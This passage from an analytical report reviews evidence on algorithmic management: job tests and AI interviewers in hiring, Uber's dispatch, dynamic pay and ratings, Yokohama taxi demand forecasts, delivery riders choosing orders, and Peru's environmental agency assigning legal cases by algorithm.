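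Hoffman and colleagues had no data on job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had declined would look like someone who ignored the test. They therefore repeated the analysis using only groups with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where this is less likely, and the result held. They also compared applicants whom a manager passed over and then hired in a later month with the lower-rated applicants hired ahead of them. Greens passed over for a red stayed about 14% longer than the red. Greens passed over for a yellow stayed only about 4% longer than the yellow, which could be due to chance.

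This is good evidence that many overrides were mistakes, but it doesn't show that the firms should have banned them. Managers differed in how often they overrode the test, and nobody randomly took away some managers' right to do so. A ban would have blocked good overrides as well as bad ones, and might have demoralised the managers.

The jobs also suited algorithmic hiring unusually well. The work was uniform, and the managers who hired people generally did not supervise them afterwards, so these managers had little chance to learn from their hiring mistakes. At Peru's environmental agency, by contrast, managers' discretion raised output.

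### Retention and performance

Both studies measure retention reliably, because employers record when people start and leave, but they define it differently. Hoffman and colleagues measured how long each hire stayed and found that the test reduced turnover. Jabarian and Henkel mainly report the share of all applicants who were in the job after a month. That share can rise without any change in turnover, as it did in their experiment.

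Both studies have much weaker evidence on how well people did the job. Hoffman and colleagues had data on output per hour for only about a quarter of hires, at six of the 15 firms. The test's effect on output was small and could have been zero. Managers who made more exceptions didn't hire more productive people, so they apparently weren't giving up retention to get better workers.

Jabarian and Henkel's 2025 paper does not measure performance directly. It does show that about 59% of the people who left did so voluntarily, whichever interviewer they had, so employers were not dismissing more of the people the AI had interviewed. The 2026 version reports no decline in productivity, which is reassuring but also means the AI's interviews did not identify better workers. By most productivity figures, a worker who stays for a year and politely gives wrong answers would also count as a success.

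### Could applicants game the interview?

Jabarian and Henkel list applicants who repeat buzzwords or read from a script among the risks an AI interviewer has to handle. Someone on the phone at home could also have a chatbot suggest answers. A rich vocabulary and complex sentences were among the features that predicted offers in the human interviews, and a chatbot can easily supply both. Its answers could fool a human interviewer too, though recruiters might notice them when listening to the recording.

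Gaming does the most damage when applicants differ in how well they do it. Suppose one applicant deserves a score of 70 and another deserves 60. If both gain 15 points by using AI, the better one still ranks higher, but if only the weaker one does, the order reverses. *Screening AI-equipped applicants* (2026) argues mathematically that any hiring rule loses more information when applicants vary more in their ability to manipulate what an employer sees. A related problem already appears in written applications, where *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025) finds that AI helped weaker writers tailor their cover letters, which made the letters less useful for telling applicants apart.

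The two hiring studies don't settle whether applicants will learn to game the screening. The benefit of the job test appeared to grow in the years after firms introduced it, which suggests that applicants did not quickly learn the right answers, but they had no chatbots to help them. PSG's experiment lasted three months and began only weeks after a pilot, so applicants had little time to learn what the AI rewarded. PSG could check for gaming by comparing people who apply from home with those who take the AI's call at a recruitment centre. If gaming spreads, the home applicants' interview scores should rise over time without any improvement in how long they stay in the job.

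Recruiters trying to catch cheats can also turn away real candidates. Cawley (2026), in *No recruiting team can talk to thousands of people*, reports a study in which 90% of recruiters admitted doing this because they had mistaken candidates for AI.

### Interviewing is not the same as hiring

PSG's AI collected information, and recruiters decided whom to hire. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment systems, concludes that the experiment does not show that AI can select staff on its own across occupations. The job test influenced decisions more because it rated applicants, but managers could ignore it. The evidence therefore supports using AI to conduct first interviews for high-volume, entry-level jobs, and giving managers a score that they have to take seriously. It is much weaker evidence for letting an AI agent decide whom to hire. An AI agent has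 hired staff itself at Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, but that is a single shop with no comparison group.

Even at PSG, software had some power to turn people away. Online applicants first received an "engagement score" based on how much detail they gave, and those below a threshold never got an interview. This simple rule had more authority over them than the AI interviewer did. The AI may also have had some authority in practice, because applicants whose interviews it ended early probably never reached the compulsory test.

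An AI could be good at questioning applicants but bad at judging them. Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?* (2026) describes tests of two AI recruitment platforms in which the same algorithm gave identical CVs different scores. Generic AI-written CVs that left out obvious information also scored higher than human-written ones. If an agent like this made the final decision, an applicant's chances could depend partly on luck and on which chatbot they used to write their CV.

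*A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) describes interviews in which applicants submit answers online without talking to anyone, and notes that algorithms now widely assess those answers. Employers may have reasons other than accuracy to keep a person involved. The review of recruitment systems cites two studies in which applicants reacted better to a company when a human manager reviewed the AI's rejection. This human check adds little protection if the manager approves almost every AI decision, but Hoffman and colleagues' results suggest that a manager who often overrules a good algorithm can make hiring worse.

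## Ride-hailing, where dispatch, pricing and ratings replace a supervisor

The employers in the call-centre studies left hiring decisions to people, whereas Uber barely selects its drivers. In *How Uber Steers Its Drivers Toward Better Performance*, Savchuk (2025) explains that the company checks applicants' driving and criminal records and makes sure they have a licence, registration and insurance. Software then assigns their trips, sets their pay, monitors their driving and starts the process of removing people with low ratings.

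How well algorithmic management works in ride-hailing depends on what it is compared with. In 2015, drivers for UberX, Uber's main service, had a passenger in the car for far more of their working time than taxi drivers did in most of the American cities studied, although the dispatch software probably explains only part of the gap. In Britain, a study found that drivers' real hourly pay fell by about 14% after Uber introduced a new pay algorithm in 2023, but it can't show how much of the fall the algorithm caused.

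### Trips, prices and stars

When a passenger requests a ride, the software offers the trip to a driver, who can accept or decline. Uber records how often each driver accepts. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) reports that London drivers suspected the system of sending fewer trips to people who had just turned some down. One driver said that after two refusals and a quiet spell he would take the next trip "whether it suits me or not". Nobody has shown that the software penalizes refusals, but the suspicion alone can make drivers accept trips they don't want.

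Uber's pay rules used to be simple. In New York in 2016, an UberX fare was $2.55 plus $0.35 a minute and $1.75 a mile, and Uber applied a surge multiplier to the total when demand was high. A two-mile, ten-minute trip cost $9.55 at normal times and $19.10 with a multiplier of two, before taxes and tolls. Uber usually kept 20% to 30%, and the driver got the rest. Uber also paid British drivers by time and distance, taking 20% of the fare and later 25%.

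In early 2023 Uber began to replace this formula in Britain with what it calls dynamic pricing. It now sets the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip. Both depend on the route, the time, the probability that the driver or passenger will cancel, and other factors that Uber doesn't disclose. Drivers see their pay before they accept a trip, but they don't see the fare, and Uber bans them from asking the passenger.

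Passengers do much of the monitoring. *Do Digital Platforms Reduce Moral Hazard?* (Liu, Brynjolfsson and Dowlatabadi, 2019) reports that passengers rated 73.5% of New York UberX trips in the first half of 2016, and that drivers averaged 4.74 stars out of five. Uber began to consider deactivating drivers, or cutting them off from trips, when their average fell below 4.5. *Service Quality in the Gig Economy* (Athey, Castillo and Chandar, 2019) reports that the average covers a driver's last 500 trips and that Uber sends warnings as the average approaches the threshold. A few angry passengers can't push a driver with an average rating below 4.5, because a driver with 500 ratings averaging 4.74 would need more than 30 typical ratings replaced with one-star ratings.

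Liu and colleagues put the risk of deactivation at about 3%, but drivers still worry about it. Earlier interviews by Lee and colleagues found drivers who were proud of a 4.98 rating and feared for their jobs below 4.7. Deactivation resembles Amazon's write-ups, since warnings follow when a number falls below a cut-off. But Amazon's number comes from scans and changes with colleagues' speed, while Uber's comes from passengers' opinions and has a fixed threshold that drivers can know in advance.

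### Which comparator?

Many taxi drivers, the obvious comparison group for Uber drivers, never had a supervisor for software to replace. In New York, some own a medallion, the city's licence to run a cab, and others lease one by the day, week or month. Both kinds of driver keep their fares and decide where to look for passengers. Comparing them with Uber drivers therefore mostly compares algorithmic management with no management, and taxis and Uber also operate under different prices and regulations.

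The closest human equivalent of the matching software is a taxi dispatcher, who takes calls and sends cars by radio. An experiment in which a dispatcher and an algorithm shared a fleet would isolate the value of the software, but none of the studies here is such an experiment. They compare Uber with whole taxi fleets, whose drivers find passengers both on the street and by radio.

A third option is to compare a platform before and after its rules change, which works well for studying how a new pay algorithm affects drivers. Platforms have also tested new features on randomly chosen drivers, but these features have more often been advice than new rules on pay or discipline.

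### Time and miles with a passenger

Cramer and Krueger (2016), in *Disruptive Change in the Taxi Business*, measured the share of drivers' working time, or of the distance they drove, with a passenger in the car. For UberX, working time meant all the time with the app switched on. The table shows four of the five cities they studied.

| City | Measure | Taxis | UberX | UberX's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
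| Boston | Time | 32.0% | 46.1% | 44% |
| San Francisco | Time | 38.5% | 54.3% | 41% |
| New York | Time | 49.5% | 51.2% | 3.5% |
| Los Angeles | Miles | 40.7% | 64.2% | 58% |

In Seattle, the share of miles driven with a passenger was 41% higher for UberX drivers than for taxi drivers. The average advantage across the cities was 38%, so UberX drivers could charge 28% less than taxis and still earn the same revenue per hour. The difference also affects traffic, because for every mile with a passenger, a Los Angeles taxi drove 1.46 miles empty and an UberX car drove 0.56.

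Uber supplied its own figures, and Krueger had earlier co-written a paper that Uber commissioned. The taxi figures come mostly from 2013 and the Uber figures from 2015, which probably favours the taxis because they had less competition in 2013. In Seattle, the share of taxi miles with a passenger fell from 45.7% in 2013 to 32.6% in 2014, perhaps because Uber was taking customers. Part of a platform's advantage over taxis can therefore come from taking their passengers, which leaves taxis driving more of their miles empty.

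Cramer and Krueger suggest four causes of the gap, and only one is the matching software. Another is scale. If cars are spread at random and one app has four times as many as a taxi firm, its nearest free car will be about half as far away on average, even if both use the same software. The third is regulation, because a taxi that drops someone off outside its licensed area often can't pick up a passenger there. The fourth is that Uber drivers choose their own hours, and surge pricing draws them out when demand is high. Surge pricing is also algorithmic management, but of pay rather than dispatch. Longer taxi shifts don't seem to explain the gap, since UberX drivers who worked at least seven hours in a day did as well as the rest.

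In a simulation of New York's taxi market, drivers who knew where the closest passenger was spent 9.3% less time searching. In practice, New York taxi drivers spent 49.5 of every 100 minutes with a passenger and 50.5 without one. Cutting the 50.5 minutes by 9.3% leaves 45.8, which raises the share of time with a passenger to 51.9%. That is slightly more than UberX achieved, so on this rough estimate, better matching alone could explain the whole gap between UberX and taxis in New York.

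The same cut in Boston would raise the taxis' share from 32.0% to only 34.2%, closing about 2 of the 14 percentage points between taxis and UberX. Matching software may help more in Boston than in New York, where street hailing works well because the city is dense. Still, most of the gain in the other cities could come from scale, looser regulation and flexible hours. An employer with a fixed fleet and fixed shifts should expect much less than 40% from better dispatch software.

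### Demand forecasts for taxi drivers in Yokohama

*AI, Skill, and Productivity* (Kanazawa, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2022) isolates the effect of one piece of software much better. It covers taxi drivers in Yokohama, Japan, where online ride-hailing services were not allowed at the time. The drivers worked for taxi companies, which paid them a share of their fares with a guaranteed minimum. They spent 58% of their working time, excluding breaks, looking for customers. In December 2019 a technology company gave about 500 of them free use of AI Navi, a prediction model that suggests a route where the driver is most likely to find a customer.

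Drivers chose when to switch the AI on and turned to it when business was slow, so searches with it on took 15.6 minutes on average, against 11.7 with it off. To account for this, the researchers compared searches by the same driver, adjusting for the district and the exact hour. They found that the AI cut search time by 5.1%, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 1% to 9%. A second method, which used how unfamiliar a driver was with the place where the last passenger got out, gave a similar answer.

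The gain depended on skill, which the researchers measured by how quickly each driver had found customers in the previous two months. The AI cut search time by 7.4% for the least skilled third of drivers and by 6.1% for the middle third, and it made no clear difference for the best third. The best drivers followed the suggested routes about as often as the others, so they probably already knew where to go. Suggested replies in call centres also helped the weakest workers most.

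Cutting search time by 5% raises trips per hour by only about 3%, since drivers also spend time carrying passengers. The trips were no shorter or cheaper than usual. The city as a whole may have gained less, because only about 6% of its taxi drivers had the AI. A driver who reaches a customer first may be taking the fare from another driver, and if every driver had the same forecast, many taxis might head for the same street.

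Drivers were free to ignore AI Navi, and more than 60% never tried it. Those who did had it on for only a small share of their searches. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration in Gig Work* notes that platforms can't easily enforce the use of such tools, including the software that helped workers find products in shops in a randomised experiment at Instacart, an American grocery-delivery platform. A dispatch system doesn't have this problem, because a driver who ignores it gets no passengers.

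### Detours by taxi and Uber drivers

A supervisor would have trouble catching a driver who takes a passenger the long way round. To detect these detours, Liu and colleagues matched New York taxi and UberX trips that started and ended at the same spots, on the same streets and in the same direction of traffic, no more than 15 minutes apart. The drivers in each pair faced the same best route, so a difference in distance reflects a difference in behaviour.

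On airport trips with metered taxi fares, taxis drove 8% further than Uber cars on average, and even further when the passenger was from out of town. There was no difference on short trips within Manhattan, or on trips between Manhattan and JFK Airport, where taxis charge a flat fare and a detour earns the driver nothing.

The JFK result also helps to rule out the explanation that Uber drivers had better navigation. JFK trips are longer than the metered airport trips, so satellite navigation should have helped Uber drivers at least as much there. The taxi drivers' longer routes also took more time, so they weren't chosen to save time. Taxi drivers who moved to Uber started to take more direct routes. One of the three researchers worked for Uber, which supplied the data, but a false result would be unlikely to pass all these checks by chance.

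The researchers credit Uber's tools, which let passengers follow the route on their own phones, rate the driver and complain in the app. Uber adjusted the fare on one trip in 170, most often because of an inefficient route, while New York's taxi regulator received one complaint for every 6,356 trips. These figures don't show that Uber trips went wrong more often, since complaining about a taxi took far more effort.

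The software accounts for only part of the improvement, though, because a flat fare also stopped taxi detours without any monitoring. An employer worried about cheating may do better to remove the incentive for it before paying for a system that monitors everyone.

### How drivers game surge pricing

Uber's monitoring worked less well when drivers could earn more by cheating. The published version of *Do Digital Platforms Reduce Moral Hazard?* reports that Uber drivers also took long routes on airport trips during surge pricing.

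Under the New York price formula, a detour that adds one mile and three minutes raises the fare by $2.80 at normal prices, and a driver who pays 25% commission keeps $2.10 of that. With a surge multiplier of two, the passenger pays $5.60 more and the driver keeps $4.20. The multiplier is fixed when the passenger requests the ride, so the driver earns the higher rate on the extra mile even if prices have returned to normal by the time of the detour.

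When a driver takes a detour during surge pricing, the passenger loses time and money, and other people wait longer because the detour ties up a car when cars are scarce. Surge pricing is meant to bring more cars to busy places, so detours partly defeat its purpose. Uber loses some trust but also collects commission on the inflated fare, which weakens its incentive to stop detours. There seems to be no public estimate of the total loss.

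Drivers could in principle also create a surge by logging off together, because the multiplier responds to a shortage of cars. This would require coordination, whereas a driver can take a detour alone. The studies here don't measure how often drivers do this.

Setting the driver's pay before the trip, as Uber now does in Britain, should remove most of the reward for detours, since extra miles earn little or nothing. But it also gives drivers a stronger reason to be selective about which trips they accept. With a fixed pay rule, drivers usually adapt to whatever it rewards, and the platform then changes the rule. An AI agent that set pay could consider the route, the traffic and the driver's explanation before paying for extra miles, but drivers would learn which explanations it accepted.

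### Warnings and feedback on driving

Athey and colleagues studied the driving quality of Uber drivers in Chicago in early 2017, using data on speed, braking and acceleration from the drivers' phones. Drivers who were warned about a low rating drove more steadily, handled their phones less and took more efficient routes. They improved after a single warning and kept it up even after Uber told them they were no longer at risk of deactivation. This suggests that they not only feared deactivation but also hadn't known how they compared with other drivers. However, Uber didn't randomise the warnings, and drivers warned after an unusually bad spell would probably improve a little anyway.

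Uber already sent all drivers a weekly report that compared them with others. It also gave a randomly chosen group a dashboard that showed how they had driven on each trip, with no penalties attached. Their driving improved more than the control group's, and most of the gain came from the worst tenth of drivers. This is the best evidence here that automatic feedback improves driving on a platform.

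It is less clear that the whole system beats human licensing. The 2019 version of the study found that UberX trips were 0.16 standard deviations better than similar licensed taxi trips booked through the Uber app. The published version, *Service Quality on Online Platforms*, describes the two as comparable. UberX drivers braked and accelerated more gently, according to Savchuk, while taxi drivers used their phones less and took quicker routes. Chicago's taxi drivers must take a two-week course and pass an exam, so a similar result without either is still notable. One of the researchers worked for Uber during the study.

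The wording of feedback can matter as much as its accuracy. *Nudging Drivers to Safety* (Choudhary, Shunko and colleagues, 2019) reports a field experiment in India with ordinary motorists, not platform drivers. An app's developers had recruited them, mostly through social media and text messages, and their scores had no effect on pay. The app rated each trip from 0 to 100. From July to October 2018, it sent a message every three days comparing the driver's latest score with their personal best, personal average or previous score. A control group got a neutral message. The main analysis covers 529 drivers and about 105,000 trips.

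Messages that compared a driver's score with their personal best or average improved scores by about 18% of a standard deviation, while comparisons with the previous score had no clear effect. The published version of *Nudging Drivers to Safety* says this is because a single trip's score varies too much to be a useful target. The mean score rose by 2.7 points in the personal-average group and fell by 2.3 in the control group, so nearly half of the measured benefit came from preventing a decline. An earlier study by some of the same researchers found that plain feedback made driving worse on average.

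Choudhary and colleagues also report that the improvement would lengthen the time between accidents by nearly 1.8 years. The app's developer estimated this figure from the scores. Nobody counted accidents, and three months would have been too short to do so.

In a 2025 trial published by the AAA Foundation, an American road-safety organisation, phone-based feedback also helped ordinary drivers, reducing speeding by 11% to 13% and hard braking by 16% to 21% relative to a group that got none. The gains lasted at least six weeks after the feedback stopped. Handheld phone use didn't change. Neither trial involved an employer, so participants had no reason to fear a bad score. If a platform used the same data to deactivate drivers, their driving might improve more, or they might mount their phones carefully and drive badly in ways the phone doesn't record.

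### Dynamic pay in Britain

Binns and colleagues worked with Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that represents gig workers, and used data protection law to get Uber's records on 258 drivers who volunteered their data. The records cover more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. The researchers compared Uber before and after it introduced dynamic pricing, which began in London in February 2023 and reached the rest of the country by that summer.

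After inflation, average pay fell from £22.20 an hour in the year before the change to £19.06 in the year after. These figures count all the time a driver was logged in and available, and they don't deduct fuel, insurance or maintenance. Uber counts only the time a driver spends on the way to a passenger or carrying one. By that measure pay fell only 3%, from £37.01 to £35.91.

Dividing one measure by the other implies that drivers were busy for about 60% of their logged-in time before the change and 53% after it. Roughly four fifths of the fall in hourly pay therefore came from more waiting, and the rest from lower pay while driving. In most months since 2023, drivers spent more time waiting than carrying passengers.

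Drivers at a workshop blamed the extra waiting on a recruitment drive that had put thousands of new drivers on the road, so the pay algorithm may not be the main cause. Extra drivers shorten passengers' waits and cost Uber little, because it doesn't pay for waiting time. A company that paid its drivers by the hour would have a strong reason to limit their number. A human manager decides how many drivers to take on, and better dispatch software would not reverse that decision.

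The algorithm had a clearer effect on how Uber divides each fare. Uber's average cut stayed at 25%, but the median rose to 29%. On some trips Uber took more than half the fare, and on others it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid. The percentage tended to be higher on expensive trips, so the average across trips understates Uber's share of total fares. For example, if Uber takes 15% of a £10 fare and 35% of a £40 fare, its average cut is 25%, but it keeps £15.50 of the £50, or 31%.

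Binns and colleagues estimate that Uber's revenue after paying the driver rose by 38%, from £8.47 to £11.70 per hour of driving. The increase probably overstates the effect of dynamic pricing. The earlier period runs from January 2020 to February 2022, so it includes a year in which Uber's commission was still 20%, and the comparison doesn't appear to adjust for inflation. Records for the year immediately before dynamic pricing don't include fares.

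Of the 114 drivers who worked throughout the year before the change and the year after it, 93 earned less per hour afterward and 21 earned more. The two groups had earned similar amounts before the change, and they didn't differ clearly in experience or hours worked. Those who earned more accepted a somewhat larger share of the trips they were offered. This could mean that the software rewards acceptance, as drivers suspect, or that people who accept more trips wait less.

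Binns and colleagues also argue that pay became harder to predict, but their evidence is inconsistent. They trained statistical models on one year's trips and used them to estimate pay in a later year. They scored the estimates with R-squared, where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. A model trained on 2021 data predicted 2022 pay well (0.84), while one trained on 2022 data failed completely for 2023 (−54). Yet a model trained on 2017 data predicted 2023 pay reasonably well (0.79), and one trained on 2019 data did about as well for 2024 (0.83). If dynamic pricing had made old patterns useless, these older models should have failed too. Uber changed the format of its records in February 2022, which may have spoiled that year's data. A model trained on 2023 data predicted 2024 pay very well, so drivers could probably relearn what a trip is worth.

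The study can't isolate the effect of the algorithm, as Binns and colleagues acknowledge, because passenger demand, traffic and the number of drivers changed at the same time. The staged rollout might have provided a comparison group, but Uber never published the dates for each region, and most of the drivers in the study worked in London. Drivers who volunteered through a campaign group may also have had worse experiences than the other 100,000 or so Uber drivers in Britain.

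Uber rejected the findings, telling the BBC (*Uber fares up despite driver income decline*) that it did not recognise the figures, that some claims were "totally false" and that its average share of fares had been stable for several years. It also said that its British drivers had earned more than £1 billion between January and March 2025. According to TaxiPoint's *Uber rejects University of Oxford study* (2025), this was up from a year earlier.

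These replies are compatible with most of the study. Total earnings can rise while hourly pay falls if more people drive or drivers wait longer, and Binns and colleagues also found that Uber's average cut was stable. Uber could settle much of the dispute by publishing all its drivers' hourly earnings, with waiting time counted in the hours. It now shows drivers its average share each week, but not its share of each trip. It also calculates the average differently, leaving out passenger discounts and outside fees.

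Campaigners have also made a claim that goes beyond the evidence. According to TaxiPoint, Worker Info Exchange estimated a national loss in drivers' pay by assuming that Uber's commission had risen from 20% to 30%. That is a worldwide figure, and the British records show no such rise in the average commission.

### How long drivers stay

None of these studies measures how long drivers stay. Turnover is also hard to define on a platform, because drivers can stop opening the app for a month or for good without resigning, and some work for a competitor in the meantime. Liu and colleagues give a 3% deactivation risk without a time period, so it can't be converted into a turnover rate.

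The British study could miss the drivers who reacted most strongly to lower pay. Its comparison of individuals covers only the 114 people who had kept driving for two years, which excludes anyone who gave up in the summer of 2023. At the workshop, drivers said that a graph of falling pay could help them decide whether to keep working for Uber. An employer who cut pay in the same way would see departures in its payroll records, but a platform that can replace drivers quickly may barely notice them.

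### Letting riders choose their orders

Dispatch software can give workers more or less choice, and one randomised experiment in food delivery has tested the difference. Kyung's *Algorithm as Boss or Coworker?* describes the experiment, which was run with one of Asia's largest unions of delivery riders. The riders all worked for a food-delivery app with about 60% of the local market. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three conditions: the algorithm assigned each order and riders had no say, the algorithm recommended a list of orders and riders chose from it, or riders worked without the algorithm.

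Riders who chose from a list took longer to deliver than riders with assigned orders, but they made more profit for the distance they travelled. They also felt more competent and independent than either of the other groups. *Algorithm as Boss or Coworker?* (Chan, Kyung and colleagues, 2023) concludes that letting riders choose could also benefit the platform, presumably because satisfied riders are easier to keep. The experiment didn't measure this, and slower deliveries are a disadvantage for the platform and its customers.

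The result fits the overrides at Alibaba, where packers sometimes knew better than the software which box to use. Similarly, a rider may know that a restaurant is always late or that a building has no lift. But the gain may instead come from riders with a choice taking the best-paid orders and leaving the rest to colleagues, in which case it would shrink if every rider could choose. The platform could test the two explanations by giving the choice to all riders in some districts and none in others.

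Survey evidence on how much control works best is weaker. Arunkumar, Nivethitha and colleagues (2025), in *When Algorithms Manage Humans*, surveyed 464 Indian gig workers in food delivery, ride-hailing and parcel delivery. Supportive practices such as training and fair pay went with better performance, but this link was weaker among workers who reported moderate algorithmic control than among those who reported a little or a lot. The researchers suggest that strict control works when its rules are clear, but their questions mostly measured strictness, not clarity. The workers also rated their own performance, and only once, so the survey can't show that control changed it.

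Platforms that let couriers choose their orders still have to get the unpopular ones delivered. They can raise the pay for those orders until someone accepts, or assign them to a courier who may refuse. Dynamic pay already lets Uber offer more for a trip that drivers are likely to turn down.

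## Peru's environmental agency, where an algorithm replaced team leaders

It matters more which analyst gets a legal case than which nearby driver gets an Uber trip. In 2023 Peru's environmental enforcement agency, OEFA, tested having an algorithm assign cases instead of team leaders. Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026), in *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, estimate that the algorithm lowered the share of cases that analysts finished by the end of the year by about 5 percentage points, from a base near 40%. Suggested completion dates raised that share by about 4 points. Both estimates are imprecise. The algorithm also ignored differences in skill, so the experiment is better evidence against this algorithm than against automated assignment in general.

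### Legal cases with a deadline

OEFA's inspectors report suspected violations of environmental rules, and analysts in its sanctions unit turn the reports into legal cases. For each case they draft the charges, then a report on the company's responsibility, and then the decision, which may include a fine. Each analyst specialises in one of eight sectors, such as mining, fishing or fuel retail.

The agency must decide a case within nine months of notifying the company of the charges, and it can extend this deadline once by up to three months. If it misses the deadline, it has to drop the case. The agency's appeals tribunal, the Tribunal de Fiscalización Ambiental, closed a 2023 hydrocarbons case in *Resolución N° 256-2025-OEFA/TFA-SE* (2025) because the agency had missed the deadline.

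Team leaders used to hand out cases at their discretion, often unevenly. By 2023 the agency saw its backlog as a serious problem and hired dozens of temporary analysts for about half a year. About 60 of the 95 analysts in the experiment had joined that year. The agency also built the algorithm with a consultant's help to balance workloads and stop cases from expiring.

### How the algorithm filled each analyst's time

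The algorithm treated each analyst's time as a knapsack problem. The name comes from a hiker who has to choose what to pack when not everything fits. Each item has a size and a value, and the aim is to get the most value into the bag. At the agency, the bag was an analyst's working time, the size of a case was the number of days it should take, and its value reflected its importance or urgency. Suppose an analyst has 20 working days and these five cases:

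| Case | Expected days | Value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 11 | 9 |
| B | 9 | 6 |
| C | 8 | 6 |
| D | 7 | 6 |
| E | 5 | 4 |

All five would take 40 days, so some have to wait. An analyst who starts with the most valuable case, A, has time for only one more and can reach a total value of at most 15. The best choice is C, D and E, which fill the 20 days exactly and are worth 16. With five cases there are only 32 combinations to compare, but with 15, about the average number on a list at the agency, there are 32,768.

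Before solving this problem, the algorithm randomly shuffled the cases in each sector and split them as evenly as possible among that sector's analysts. It then solved each analyst's knapsack problem and scheduled the selected cases. The agency ran this for 100 different shuffles and used the schedule in which the most cases would finish by 31 December. Other institutions also divide work without regard to skill. *Reforming Rotations* notes that courts assign criminal cases to judges by rotation, with each new case going to the next judge in line.

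The expected times depended on a case's sector and complexity, not on the analyst. Suppose this analyst is new and needs 14 days instead of 8 for case C, which is complicated. After finishing D and E she has only 8 days left, so C stays unfinished and her total value is 10 instead of 16. A team leader might have given C to an experienced colleague and an easier case to the new analyst. The algorithm couldn't make this swap because its data didn't show that she would be slow. Running 100 shuffles didn't help, because the algorithm scored them all using the same expected times.

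Those times were also far too optimistic. The agency's schedule had every case finishing by 31 December, but analysts finished only 40% of them.

### Two treatments in one experiment

The algorithm first produced case lists for all the analysts. The agency then erased the lists of a randomly chosen control group and asked team leaders to distribute those cases among the same analysts as they saw fit, so both groups drew on the same pool of work. In the final sample, leaders assigned 572 cases to 39 analysts, and the algorithm assigned 833 cases to 56 analysts.

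The researchers also randomised whether a case displayed the algorithm's suggested completion dates, which analysts could ignore. The dates appeared on 35% of the cases that leaders assigned. Among the analysts whose lists came from the algorithm, 22 saw dates on half of their cases and the other 34 saw them on all. The researchers could therefore estimate the effect of the dates separately from the effect of who assigned the work.

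The agency didn't follow the plan exactly. It cancelled 7 of the 46 lists in the control group but only 2 of the 58 in the algorithm's group, and about 6% of the remaining cases moved to a different analyst. If it cancelled lists because it had nobody suitable for them, the control group may have had slightly stronger analysts. The two groups were similar in age, education, share of new staff and difficulty of cases, so any bias is probably small.

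### How precise the results are

The table shows the effect of each treatment, in percentage points, on the share of cases that analysts finished by 31 December. All estimates control for sector, and the adjusted ones also control for characteristics such as case complexity and analyst experience. The confidence intervals are approximate.

| Treatment | Adjusted effect | 95% confidence interval | Unadjusted effect | 95% confidence interval |
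|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm instead of team leaders | −5.0 | −10.1 to 0.1 | −4.3 | −13.1 to 4.5 |
| Suggested dates | +4.4 | −0.3 to 9.1 | +3.9 | −2.4 to 10.2 |

All four intervals include zero, though the adjusted ones only just do. The researchers also simulated 1,000 random reassignments of analysts to the two groups, and about 7% produced a gap at least as large as the real one. The algorithm probably reduced output, but the evidence is weaker than it is for AI feedback in call centres or AI interviews in hiring.

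The base of 40% is the average for all cases in the experiment. Analysts finished 44.1% of the cases that leaders assigned and 37.8% of those that the algorithm assigned. Part of this 6.3-point gap comes from differences between the groups, including their mix of sectors. A loss of 5 points on 833 cases is about 42 fewer finished cases.

The gap widened from September onwards and was largest around the end of the year, but analysts in both groups started their cases at about the same time. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Asignación automatizada y productividad de funcionarios públicos* (2026), a brief by the research organisation that worked on the trial, suggests that analysts may have seen cases as less urgent when their own boss hadn't assigned them. The similar start times make this less likely, because analysts would probably have started less urgent cases later.

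Neither treatment had a detectable effect on fines or appeals. The algorithm could have raised or lowered the appeal rate by at most about 6 percentage points from a base of 31%, which rules out a large change. The estimate for fines is much less precise, and the average fine could have fallen by about a quarter or risen by about half without the study detecting it. Fines also exist only for cases that analysts finished, so a group that left its hardest cases undone could look better than it was. The researchers also planned to compare the number of corrections to analysts' drafts, but they couldn't measure it.

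The main results also count every case equally. They don't show whether the algorithm reduced the number of cases that expired, which was one of the agency's reasons for building it.

### Did suggested dates raise output?

Among analysts whose leaders assigned the work, cases with a suggested date were 5.3 percentage points more likely to be complete by the end of the year than other cases on the same list. Among analysts who got their lists from the algorithm, the difference was 0.5 points. Ferreira and Cermeño León conclude that the dates helped only when managers kept their discretion. But when they analysed both groups together, the effect was 5.5 points smaller with the algorithm's lists, with a standard error of 6.0, so the difference between the groups could easily be due to chance.

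The dates may also have changed the order in which analysts finished cases without increasing the number they finished. For example, an analyst with two groups of five cases who always finishes four might finish two from each group if no cases had dates. If only the first group had dates, she might finish three from that group and one from the other. The dated cases would then be 40 percentage points more likely to be complete, even though she finished four cases either way.

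The best test of whether suggested dates raise total output is among analysts who had the algorithm's lists, because the researchers randomly chose which of them saw dates on all their cases and which saw dates on half. Those who saw dates on all their cases didn't finish clearly more of them overall. Among analysts with leaders' lists, those with a larger share of dated cases did finish more, but leaders decided who got those cases and may have given them to faster people. Suggested dates are cheap and apparently harmless, so the agency has little to lose by using them, but the experiment doesn't establish that they raise total output.

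### Complex cases and experienced analysts

Ferreira and Cermeño León's main explanation for the algorithm's poor results is that leaders had given difficult cases to analysts who could handle them. When leaders assigned the work, cases given to analysts with more than about five years of legal experience were 15 percentage points more likely to be complex than cases given to less experienced analysts. Under the algorithm, the difference was only 3 points and could have been due to chance.

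The loss also seems to come mostly from complex cases. The algorithm lowered the completion rate by about 1 percentage point for simple cases and 9.5 points for complex ones. This fits the explanation well, but the difference is only marginally significant. With slightly different adjustments, the difference was smaller and could have been due to chance.

A more basic problem is that experienced analysts finished about the same share of their cases as everyone else, after adjustment for complexity, caseload and other characteristics. Matching would still help if experienced analysts were better at complex cases in particular, but the study doesn't report a test of this.

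It is also unclear how much of the leaders' advantage came from soft information. Ferreira and Cermeño León suggest that leaders knew who wrote well, who understood a sector and who was reliable under pressure. But the only matching the researchers could detect was based on years of legal experience, which the agency already had in its personnel records. Leaders had known most of the analysts for a few months at most. If anything, they were more likely to give complex cases to new staff than to established staff with similar experience. The leaders may have relied on CVs as much as on daily contact.

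### The algorithm's share of the blame

Unlike the team leaders, the algorithm ignored skill and equalised workloads. The experiment measures only the combined effect of these two differences, as Cermeno Leon and Ferreira (2026) acknowledge in the trial's registry entry.

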